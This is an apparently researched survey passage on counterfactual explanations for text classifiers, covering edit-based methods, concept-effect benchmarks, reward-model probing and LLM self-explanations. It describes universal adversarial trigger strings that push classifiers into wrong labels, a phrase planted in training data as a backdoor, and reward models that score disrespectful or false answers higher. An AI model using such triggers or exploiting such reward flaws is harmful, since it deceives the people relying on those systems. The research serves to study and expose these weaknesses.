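BERT's suggestions include the original word. In an example from Pham and colleagues, the premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", and BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. Suppose a classifier depends entirely on this word, outputting 0.95 with "hot" and 0.05 with anything else. The average is then 0.9997 × 0.95 + 0.0003 × 0.05 = 0.9497, and the score is about 0.008. If BERT had given "hot" a probability of only 0.5, the average for the same classifier would have been 0.5 and the score about 4.2.

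To confirm that the score could be independent of the classifier, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time. Words like these, which BERT can predict from context, are common. BERT correctly predicted the missing word 49% of the time in film-review sentences and 60% of the time in inference pairs. Across whole datasets, randomising the weights changed many of the input marginalisation scores, but less than it changed the leave-one-out scores. On SST-2, a word's score changed sign 62% of the time with input marginalisation and 71% with leave-one-out.

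Editors don't average over replacements, so they don't have this exact fault. But an editor that has to refill "hot" in front of "air balloons" will probably write "hot" again, and the search will then give no information about how the classifier treats the word. The randomisation test would work for editors too. If a method returned much the same edits for a trained classifier and a randomised one, those edits would mostly reflect the editor.

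Pham and colleagues also noticed a bias in how researchers had evaluated input marginalisation. The method beat leave-one-out on a test that used BERT to replace words but lost on a test that deleted them, so each test favoured the method that changed the text in the same way. They found no evidence on four other measures that the natural replacements helped. MiCE's fluency scores could have a similar bias, because Ross and colleagues measured fluency with T5, the model their editor was based on. By that measure, the edited texts were about as predictable as the originals.

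### Editing an edited text

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a way to detect unnecessarily large edits without knowing the smallest one. They give the editor its own output and ask for another counterfactual. If x' is a counterfactual for x, then x is also a counterfactual for x', because it has a different label. An editor that makes minimal edits should therefore need no more changes on the way back than it made on the way out. With x'' for the second edit, the inconsistency is

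inc = max(0, d(x'', x') − d(x', x))

Suppose an editor makes the toy review negative by changing 7/10 to 4/10. Restoring the rating would make the review positive again with one change. If the editor instead changes three words to make it positive again, the editor's inconsistency is 2, and at least two of those changes were unnecessary. An inconsistency of zero doesn't show that the edits were minimal, because both could be larger than necessary by the same amount.

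Filandrianos and colleagues ran ten rounds of this test on MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, using 500 IMDb reviews and a set of newsgroup posts. The three methods differed significantly in their inconsistency. In one example, MiCE changed "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!", then inserted a stray space in the next round, an error that later rounds amplified.

This test helps separate the editor's effect from the classifier's, because it proves that the classifier would have accepted a smaller edit. The extra changes must therefore come from the editor or from the way the search uses it. But the proof holds only if the first edit changed the label. Otherwise x and x' have the same label, and x is not a counterfactual for x'. This will happen often with an editor like Polyjuice, which often fails to change the label.

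### Connectedness and stability

A plausible edit should resemble texts that people write, and similar texts should have similar explanations. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, El Zini and Awad (2022) tested MiCE and Polyjuice for both properties on 977 restaurant reviews, using the similarity of the texts' embeddings to measure the distance between them.

They call an edited text connected if a chain of real reviews links it to the original, with each step shorter than a set limit. Only about half of each method's edits were connected under the strictest setting. More were connected under looser settings, especially Polyjuice's. The unconnected edits may lie in regions where the classifier has seen no data and its labels mean little. But the sample of reviews was small, and a larger one might have included reviews that connected them. The formal definition also requires every text in the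 chain to have the same label, which a counterfactual and its original can't have. The scores therefore probably reflect only how close together the texts are.

To measure stability, El Zini and Awad compared the distance between two reviews with the distance between their counterfactuals. The two distances rose roughly in proportion, so Polyjuice and MiCE were both fairly stable, Polyjuice more so. When El Zini and Awad altered the reviews slightly without changing their meaning, Polyjuice's edits stayed as close to real reviews as before, but MiCE's moved further away.

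El Zini and Awad describe these as tests of faithfulness and attribute Polyjuice's advantage to the way it represents text internally. A simpler explanation for part of the advantage is that Polyjuice doesn't use the classifier, so an irregular decision boundary can't make its rewrites irregular. MiCE's search uses the classifier's gradients and outputs, so some of its instability may accurately reflect the classifier. An editor's stability isn't evidence that its edits match what drives the classifier's decisions, though it does make the editor easier to trust.

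### Natural text or an unfiltered search

Without a plausibility constraint, a search returns texts like CLOSS's "I lovedoo mini series", and the classifier's reaction to such a text may have little bearing on how it treats real reviews. Adding a constraint avoids such texts but limits the search to those a language model rates as probable, so the search won't reveal that the classifier depends on something the language model rates as improbable. For example, an editor asked for a negative review would be unlikely to propose "seven/10", though that edit flips the toy model's prediction.

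Pham and colleagues met the same difficulty when they considered repairing input marginalisation by leaving the original word out of the average. When BERT gives the original word nearly all the probability, every other word has a probability near zero, so the repaired method would again test the classifier on unnatural text.

The constraint tends to matter more for larger edits. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that classifiers handle slightly unnatural text well. Deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points, and in that setting, having BERT fill the gaps improved an attribution method on tests that retrained the classifier. A strict constraint is therefore probably unnecessary when searching for one-word edits, but a method that rewrites a third of a passage needs one.

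A user who wants to predict how a classifier will treat ordinary reviews loses little if the search ignores texts that nobody would write, but one who is looking for faults or worried about attackers needs to see those texts as well.

One remedy is to let the user set the constraint. TCE-Search, the method in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, makes small changes to a text and discards any result much less predictable to a language model than the original. By default, the model's loss on the edited text can be up to 1.5 times its loss on the original. If the loss is an average per token, a review with a perplexity of 100 could become one with a perplexity of 1,000. Users can change this limit without retraining anything, and could compare the edits at different settings.

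TCE-Search ranks each candidate text t by a weighted sum of two quantities, choosing the lowest:

score(t) = (1 − w) × d(x, t) + w × max(0, (τ − p(t)) / τ)

Here p(t) is the probability of the contrast class and τ is the probability the user requires. The search starts with w = 1, which ignores distance, so any text that flips the label will do. It then repeats with w halved each time, which gives distance more weight, and keeps the closest counterfactual found so far.

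On single sentences from film reviews, TCE-Search's edits averaged 8.5% in size, compared with 56.2% for the best of ten attempts by Polyjuice. On longer texts, TCE-Search made smaller edits than MiCE to film reviews (20.7% versus 25.6%) but much larger ones to Yelp business reviews (56% versus 26.6%).

However, TCE-Search still relies on the editor's concept of the class. It fills blanks with a language model fine-tuned on texts from the target class, and draws other replacements from a list of ten words unusually common in that class. For sentiment, it also tries antonyms from a dictionary. All three methods favour words that a person would expect to matter.

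McAleese and Keane recommend methods that use both gradients and large language models, so that the classifier guides the search and the text remains readable. El Zini and Awad suggest requiring connectedness during the search, which would keep edits close to real reviews rather than to text that a language model rates as probable. The requirement would also rule out sound counterfactuals where the sample contains few real reviews.

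Testing the parts of an edit separately takes less work. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits aren't strictly minimal, which would require that no part of an edit could flip the label by itself. The table below shows the results of applying the edit "A dull plot and a weak cast. 4/10" to the toy model and two other linear classifiers, one that scores only opinion words (−0.5 for "dull", +1.2 for "wonderful", −1.0 for "weak") and one that scores only ratings (+2.0 for 7/10, −2.0 for 4/10).

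| Classifier | Original | Whole edit | Only "weak" | Only "4/10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | +1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Opinion words only | +0.7 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Ratings only | +2.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |

The whole edit flips the labels of all three classifiers, so distinguishing them takes partial edits. A real edit with 40 changed words has about a trillion combinations to test, but restoring the original words one at a time takes only a few dozen runs per pass. This can remove changes that the editor made only because it associates them with the class. But the editor wrote the changes to fit together, so undoing some can leave a sentence that no one would write.

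## From single edits to claims about a class

Restoring a review's original words one at a time can show which of the edited words changed its label, but not whether the same words would matter in another review. A claim about what "positive" means to a classifier covers all reviews, so researchers have tried looking for patterns across many edits and making the same change to many texts.

### Ratings in film reviews

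The toy review's rating edit has a real counterpart. Ross and colleagues ran MiCE, their method that uses a trained editor, on a review that praises a film's characters and acting and ends with 7/10. Changing the rating to 4/10 was enough to make a RoBERTa classifier label the review negative, although all the praise remained. Several other edits also changed ratings, so the researchers suspected that the classifier relied heavily on ratings.

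To check, they took MiCE's edits of 5,000 IMDb reviews and kept the 902 whose edit distance was at most 5% of the review's length, because they were looking for simple patterns. For each token t, they calculated two ratios:

removal ratio = (t's share of all removed tokens) / (t's share of all tokens in the original reviews)

insertion ratio = (t's share of all inserted tokens) / (t's share of all tokens in the original reviews)

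A ratio of 1 means that MiCE removes or inserts the token about as often as its frequency would predict. If "7/10" made up one in 10,000 tokens in the reviews but one in 100 removed tokens, its removal ratio would be 100. Ross and colleagues left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, since a single edit can give a very rare token a high ratio. They published the five highest-ranking tokens of each kind, but not their ratios.

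| Change of label | What MiCE did | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | Removed | 4/10, 4 | ridiculous, horrible, predictable |
| Negative to positive | Inserted | 10 | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining |
| Positive to negative | Removed | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9 | enjoyable |
| Positive to negative | Inserted | 1, 4 | awful, disappointed, annoying |

Nine of the 20 tokens are numbers, and all nine fit the suspected pattern. Ross and colleagues concluded that when a review contains a score, the classifier may rely on the score alone.

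The ranking supports the weaker claim that when a very small edit flips the label, it often involves a rating. The 902 edits cover only 18% of the reviews, and a review with a rating is more likely to be included if changing the rating easily flips the label. The editor may also have affected the ranking. IMDb's labels come from the reviewers' scores, so an editor trained on these reviews can learn that ratings correlate with labels and may propose new ratings regardless of which classifier it is explaining.

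A direct test is to change only the rating in many reviews and count how many labels change. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 IMDb reviews and edited 100 test reviews that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the classifier's labels. Subtracting it from ten, so that 1 became 9, changed 34%. Setting it to the opposite extreme, 1 in a positive review and 10 in a negative one, changed 38%.

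This classifier uses ratings, but 62% of the labels stayed the same even with the most contrary rating, so it can't be relying on the score alone. The classifier that Ross and colleagues studied was a larger model and may have relied on ratings more. The difference between 9% and 34% shows that most of the flips required a contrary rating, not just the loss of a favourable one. An edit from 7/10 to 4/10 may therefore be better evidence about the effect of "4/10" than about why the review was originally positive.

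Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the reliance on ratings an artifact because they assume the task is to infer an opinion from text that doesn't state the label. But under IMDb's labelling rule, relying on the rating is a correct way to classify a review.

### A pattern known in advance

Nobody knows the true criterion of an ordinary classifier, so it is hard to tell whether recurring edits have revealed it. One exception is a reading-comprehension classifier that Ross and colleagues deliberately corrupted. In 10% of its training passages, they put "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer, to encourage the classifier to pick whichever answer was closest to the phrase. They could do this only where a sentence shared at least four consecutive words with the correct answer and did not overlap more with a wrong one, so 11,188 of the 87,866 training items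 were eligible.

One of MiCE's edits is to a passage about a man whose four children all went to a certain university. The question is how many of them went there. The editor added the planted phrase, followed by a remark that three of them got good marks there. The classifier then changed its answer from "all" to "three", although the statement that all of them went was still in the passage.

This edit alone fits several explanations. The classifier might be responding to the phrase, or only to a new mention of "three". The phrase stands out only because it recurs in 17.2% of the edits, so a developer who read 20 of them could expect to see it three or four times. Counting single tokens, as in the study of film reviews, might flag "interesting" and "note" but would not identify the phrase.

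The 17.2% partly reflects how often the editor proposes the phrase, so it doesn't measure how strongly the classifier depends on it. Inserting the phrase before a wrong answer in every test passage and counting the changed answers would measure that dependence directly, as the rating test did for film reviews.

### Sentiment words and word overlap

Pope and Fern looked for patterns by reading the edits that CLOSS, their gradient-guided search, produced. They describe what they noticed and give examples, but not counts.

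In film reviews, CLOSS often changed one or two sentiment words while the rest of the text still supported the original label. One review calls an episode of *Columbo* one of the best ever, with an ingenious plot and excellent supporting actors. Replacing "best" with "worst" made a BERT classifier label the review negative, and "worse" had the same effect on RoBERTa. Pope and Fern suggest that the label may depend on a few sentiment words and not on most of the input.

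CLOSS was bound to produce such examples because its search favours small edits. Its edits averaged roughly two tokens per review. They show that changing a couple of words can be enough to change the classifier's label, but not that the other words have no effect. To test whether the other words matter, one could keep "worst", make the rest of the *Columbo* review more or less favourable, and see whether the classifier's score changes.

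Some edits are harder to interpret. The model classified a rapturous review as negative after CLOSS changed "this underrated movie" to "thisecrated movie". Pope and Fern remark that the new string doesn't seem related to sentiment. Its resemblance to "desecrated" might explain the effect, but "consecrated" has the same ending.

They also noticed that a small edit is often enough to correct a misclassified review. RoBERTa wrongly labelled one lukewarm review positive, and replacing "good" with "decent" changed the label to negative. BERT had labelled the same review negative, and CLOSS needed two changes to switch that label to positive. A label that flips so easily may deserve less trust, although it is not necessarily wrong.

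On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, the edits suggested that BERT relied on words the two shared. One question asks when Luther's last sermon was, and the sentence gives the date of "his last sermon". Changing "last" to "traveling" in the question changed BERT's prediction from answered to not answered. Another question asks who the "commentators" for a Super Bowl broadcast were, and the sentence reports that the broadcaster had reached an agreement to show the game. Changing "commentators" to "agreements" made the question nonsensical, yet the prediction changed from not answered to answered.

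Pope and Fern conclude that the classifiers rely heavily on overlapping words. The Super Bowl edit is the better evidence, since no reader would accept that answer. The result of the Luther edit is also consistent with a classifier that understands the question, because a sentence about Luther's last sermon doesn't show when a travelling sermon took place. Changing "last" to "final" would distinguish between the two explanations, since it reduces the overlap without changing the answer.

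Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, found a related tendency by comparing similar SNLI items that had different labels. In one item, the premise describes a crowd walking towards something, most of them with backpacks, and the hypothesis says they are heading for something that requires a backpack. A RoBERTa model predicted entailment, though the correct label is neutral. Like Pope and Fern, they inferred the pattern from examples and did not measure how common it was.

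### Do people and programs change the same words?

If a classifier's criterion resembled the human concept, we might expect a program to edit the same words as a person. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with the human edits in the IMDb contrast set of Gardner and colleagues, using the 76 reviews for which the human edit also changed their classifier's label. The edits were similar in size, at 14.9% of the review for people and 17.9% for MiCE. But on average, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the original tokens that people changed.

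A program that changed 18% of the tokens at random would change about 18% of the tokens people changed, so MiCE agreed with people more often than chance, but not by a wide margin. The overlap between two people editing the same review would be a more useful comparison.

Both edits flipped the classifier's label on every one of these reviews, so the classifier responded to the human changes too. The low figure therefore doesn't show that it ignores the words that matter to people. A review usually expresses its opinion more than once, so there are several ways to reverse it. The two editors also had different aims, since the people were trying to change the true label and did not consult a model.

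The comparison also does not show that the classifier's criterion matches the human one, because it left out every review for which the human edit failed to change the classifier's label. A difference between the two criteria would be easiest to see in those reviews.

### Strings that work on almost any text

A search can also aim for generality from the start. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string, called a trigger, that pushes almost any text into a chosen class when added to it. Their search minimises the average loss over a whole dataset:

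trigger = argmin_s average over x of L(q, f(s + x))

Here s is the string, q is the contrast class and L is the classifier's loss, which is low when the classifier gives q a high probability. The search starts with a string such as "the the the". It uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose replacements for each word, but averages the gradient over a batch of texts, so a word generally has to lower the loss on many of them to be chosen.

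When Wallace and colleagues searched for strings that would fool a sentiment classifier, they banned words that express sentiment, since finding "amazing" would be uninformative. They found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive film-review sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut its accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. Such strings are hard to interpret as evidence of what "positive" means to the classifier. Later work, such as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), has continued the search for more natural strings.

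The SNLI triggers were single words added to the front of the hypothesis, and they were easier to interpret. The researchers searched for them using two models and kept a third to test whether the triggers would transfer.

| Correct label | Word added | Accuracy, first model | Accuracy, second model | Accuracy, held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
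| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, the second model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. This error may be partly understandable because, unlike "championship", "nobody" can negate a sentence. The held-out model failed just as badly, which suggests that the pattern comes from the training data rather than a quirk of one network.

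Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each word in SNLI's hypotheses is associated with each label. They used pointwise mutual information, log[p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))], which is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. The triggers scored very highly, and "nobody" ranked first for its target label. They then took words directly from the ranking for contradiction instead of searching for them. Adding "tv", which almost never appears in SNLI's entailment examples, cut the second model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%.

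The same word changed the label of nearly every pair, which is much stronger evidence for a general claim than a collection of single edits. But a trigger can reveal only the parts of a criterion that a fixed string can activate. Hardly any contradictions became entailments, and Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. No fixed string can raise that overlap in every pair. A search for triggers could therefore easily miss the reliance on shared words that CLOSS's edits suggested for QNLI.

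Triggers for a question-answering model were less closely tied to individual words. Each trigger contained a false answer, which the model picked for almost half of all "who", "when" and "where" questions. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the model picked the false answer every time. The model apparently selects a phrase of the right type, such as a name after "who", and the rest of the question makes it less likely to select a false one.

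### The average effect of a concept

Concepts often describe what a class means better than individual words do. A restaurant critic's rating depends on the food and the service, and a review can praise the food in many different words. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore measured the effects of whole concepts. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, became negative or disappeared, while everything else stayed the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts in all, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

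The effect of a concept on the classifier's output for one review is the difference between its outputs for the two versions:

effect(x, x') = f(x') − f(x)

A concept's overall effect is the average of these differences over all pairs with the same change. Using the human ratings in place of f gives the concept's effect on people. The table compares the two, in stars, for a BERT classifier trained to predict the rating.

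| Concept | Negative to positive: people | Negative to positive: BERT | Positive to unmentioned: people | Positive to unmentioned: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues describe BERT's effects as well aligned with the human ones. Food has the largest effect on both by a clear margin, and for changes from negative to positive, all four concepts rank in the same order. But the effect on BERT is about 45% larger than on people when service goes from bad to good, and only half as large when praise for the noise level is removed. Such comparisons come closer than flipped labels to describing how a model's criterion differs from the human concept.

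The editors chose their edits without looking for flips, so the average includes edits that didn't cause one, which a counterfactual search discards. The edits also don't need to be minimal, and many changed most of the review.

Researchers have to name the concepts beforehand, so a study of food, service, ambiance and noise would not have revealed a reliance on ratings or on a planted phrase. An average can also hide opposite effects. If praising the decor raised the ratings of half the reviews by one star and lowered the rest by one star, its average effect would be zero.

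### Language models as concept editors

Paying people to write thousands of edits is expensive. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write them instead. The prompt specified the concept to change and the related concepts to hold fixed. They also proposed order-faithfulness as a minimum standard for explanations. If an explanation ranks one concept's influence above another's, the first concept must have the larger effect on the model being explained. On CEBaB, edits by a language model gave better estimates of concept effects than the other methods they tested.

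In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that this result did not hold on a different kind of test. CEBaB's correct answers come from human edits, which are only a guess at how the review would have read if the meal had gone differently. For LIBERTy, the researchers wrote explicit rules for how concepts influence one another, then had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into texts of over 300 words. In their job-application data, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which influence candidate quality. To make a counterfactual, they change one value, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same outline and invented author.

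They compared the methods on three datasets and five models. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method gets the order of two effects right. Edits by a language model scored 0.49, about what guessing would give. The best method scored 0.74. It looks for an existing text, rather than writing a new one, and uses the internal representations of a model trained for the same task to find one that has the new concept value and is otherwise similar.

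Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editing, and CEBaB used human edits as its standard. Pham and colleagues found a similar bias in tests of input marginalisation. LIBERTy could have its own bias, since the matching methods choose from texts that the same rules and the same language model produced. When GPT-4o judged job applications, work experience, education and race had the largest effects, but even the best method listed age instead of race.

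The same data can show how sensitive a model is to each concept. Each sensitivity below is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels. In the first dataset, the models predict from an interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work. Toker and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 on the data but only prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. The last row gives the effects that follow from the researchers' rules.

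| Model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Applications: race | Applications: gender | Applications: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Effect in the data | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that some large language models are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The table mostly fits this, but GPT-4o's sensitivity to race in the violence data was the highest of all five models and exceeded the effect in the data. A simpler explanation for the low values is that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o never saw the training data, so they could not have learned its invented effects.

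In the job-application dataset, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and experience, so a model that did not use gender itself could still appear sensitive to it. A test for direct discrimination would have to change the gender and hold the qualifications fixed.

### What makes an answer better

Newer language models used as chatbots depend on another kind of classifier, called a reward model. It gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train the chatbot towards answers that people prefer. Given two answers, the reward model picks the better one, so how it distinguishes better answers from worse ones can shape the chatbot's behaviour.

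Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, applied counterfactuals to these comparisons. They chose 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in an answer, then rewrites the answer around them to make the winning answer worse in that respect or the losing answer better. If the rewrite reverses the ranking of the two answers, it is a counterfactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which this happens.

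Jiang and colleagues calculated these flip rates for three small open reward models, using up to 500 comparisons from each of three datasets. Only one of the models, called v2, had been trained on the dataset about harmful requests. When GPT-4o made the winning answers in that dataset worse, v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness and three other attributes, including whether the answer avoided the question. They then ranked the attributes by flip rate for each model and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.68 between the other two models, but only 0.16 and 0.10 between each of them and v2.

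This is a useful check because the difference in training was known beforehand, like the planted phrase in the test of MiCE. The flip rates are harder to interpret as measures of importance because they depend on the dataset as well as the model. A rewrite that lowers an answer's score by one point will flip the preference if the rival was half a point behind, but not if it was three points behind. GPT-4o's rewrites were also far from minimal, with an average edit distance of 31% to 65% depending on the dataset, so a rewrite meant to change one attribute may have changed others.

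Individual comparisons revealed faults that the averages did not. On a prompt about betting on dog fights, v2 correctly preferred an answer that declined to help, but its score for that answer rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user or added false information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful rewrites in two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

In another comparison, v2 and v1, which differed only in their training data, both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. v1's preference flipped when GPT-4o made the answer less assertive or less relevant, among other changes, while v2's flipped only when the rewrite made the answer less sensitive or less informative. Looking only at which answer each model preferred would not have revealed this difference.

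## Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

In the tests of reward models, GPT-4o wrote the edits and another model scored them. A chatbot can do both jobs if a user asks it to label a text, then asks what small change would have led to a different label. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, an edit by the same language model whose decision it explains.

Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals takes one extra prompt and needs no gradients, separate editor or search. But the model can't test its candidates as a search program can, so it has to predict how it would label a text it hasn't labelled yet.

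### Testing the edit in a fresh context

Researchers usually ask the model to label a text, then to revise it slightly so that its label would change. They then give the revised text to the same model in a new conversation and check the label. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. It revises this to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which it labels as positive in the new conversation.

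The last step needs a new conversation because a language model's answer depends on everything in its context, including earlier turns. If the context still contains a request for a positive review, the model may answer "positive" because of the request, whatever the review says.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much this matters. They asked seven open models for counterfactuals on six datasets and tested every edit both with and without the earlier turns. Some of the largest differences were:

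| Task | Model | Valid in a fresh context | Valid with earlier turns in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |
| School maths problems | Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 99% |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 54% |

A researcher who left the earlier turns in place would have concluded that Mistral Small could usually explain its maths answers, even though none of its edits worked. Leaving them in place had the opposite effect for DeepSeek-R1 on film reviews.

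The maths results need careful interpretation because the edit had to produce one particular number. In one problem, the weight of a box starts at 2 pounds, triples, rises by 2 pounds and then doubles, which makes 16. The researchers asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, but when given the revised problem in a fresh context, it answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked. The edit changed the model's answer, so it would have counted as a success under a plain flip rate. The low scores on maths therefore reflect weak arithmetic and a demanding target as well as poor self-prediction.

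### Mapping a whole decision boundary

A valid edit can still be much larger than necessary, and for ordinary text nobody can find the smallest one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got around this by using inputs so simple that they could test every possible one. They built three datasets:

| Question for the model | Features | Possible inputs |
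|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost over $1,500,000? | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

The researchers used a template to turn each combination of features into a short description, then collected a model's label for every description, which gave them its complete decision boundary. They could then look up the nearest input with the other label and compare it with the edit the model proposed. The comparison uses only the model's own labels, so it doesn't depend on whether the model is right about incomes or house prices.

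They measured distance with Gower's distance, which averages the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range:

d(x, x') = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features. The excess distance of an edit is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest input that would have changed the label. Suppose a model's edit raises a person's age from 30 to 50 and leaves education the same. Ages in the data span 79 years, so the distance is (20/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.127. If an age of 31 would have been enough to change the label, the smallest distance is about 0.006 and the excess is about 0.12.

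Mayne and colleagues tested seven models from Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI with two requests. In the unconstrained request, they asked for a revision that would change the answer. In the minimal request, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. The table gives the results for three of the models, with excess distances averaged over valid edits only.

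| Data | Model | Unconstrained: valid | Unconstrained: excess distance | Minimal: valid | Minimal: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.14 | 15% | 0.03 |
| Income | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.5% | 0.11 | 67% | 0.02 |
| Income | o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| House prices | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
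| House prices | o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.07 |
| Heart disease | o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

With the unconstrained request, the models' edits nearly always changed their labels but went far past the boundary. On the heart disease data, OpenAI's o3 overshot by an average of half the data's span. When asked to make a cheap house expensive, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any model would call it expensive, so the edit reveals very little about o3.

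With the minimal request, most edits failed. Average validity over the seven models fell from 97% to 36% on the income data, and was about 20% on house prices and 27% on heart disease. The models found an exact minimal edit 2.9% of the time with the unconstrained request and 14.9% with the minimal one, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The small excess distances in the last column partly result from selection. A very small edit is likely to succeed only if the original was already close to the boundary, and the average excludes failed edits.

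Even a model with a fairly good idea of its boundary would fall short on about half its edits if it aimed just past the boundary and made random errors in both directions. This might explain o3's 50% validity on the income data. But the averages of 20% and 27% on the other datasets mean that the models usually changed too little.

### Ruling out other causes

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models might fail because they have no stable boundary to find. They reworded the income question in 50 ways and collected Llama 3.3 70B's labels again, with more random sampling to encourage variation. The labels changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had failed still failed under all 50 wordings. This is good evidence that the boundary is stable for one model on the simplest dataset, but they did not repeat the check on the others.

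Difficulty calculating distance may also have held back the models without extended reasoning. When the researchers gave these models a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest, they were right 58% to 72% of the time. The two DeepSeek-R1 models scored over 98% on this test and o3 scored 100%, but they still failed to find minimal edits.

The result did not depend much on the details of the experiment either. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trade-off under three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of each request.

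The remaining explanation is that the models are poor at predicting their own answers, or do not try. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B produced while looking for minimal edits to descriptions of houses. In these traces, the model compared candidate edits and calculated the distances correctly, but it never explicitly considered what it would answer itself. It often referred to the decision boundary of some external model instead. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that told it to imagine seeing each candidate in a new conversation and predict its own answer. The share of valid edits rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits overshot by slightly more.

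They suggest that training does little to encourage this ability in models. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text about the outside world, and later training usually rewards good answers. Neither rewards it for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

### Larger models and more convincing edits

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at this task. With the minimal request, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income, o3 on house prices and DeepSeek-R1 32B on heart disease. By contrast, Kalyvas and colleagues found that the flip rate rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference.

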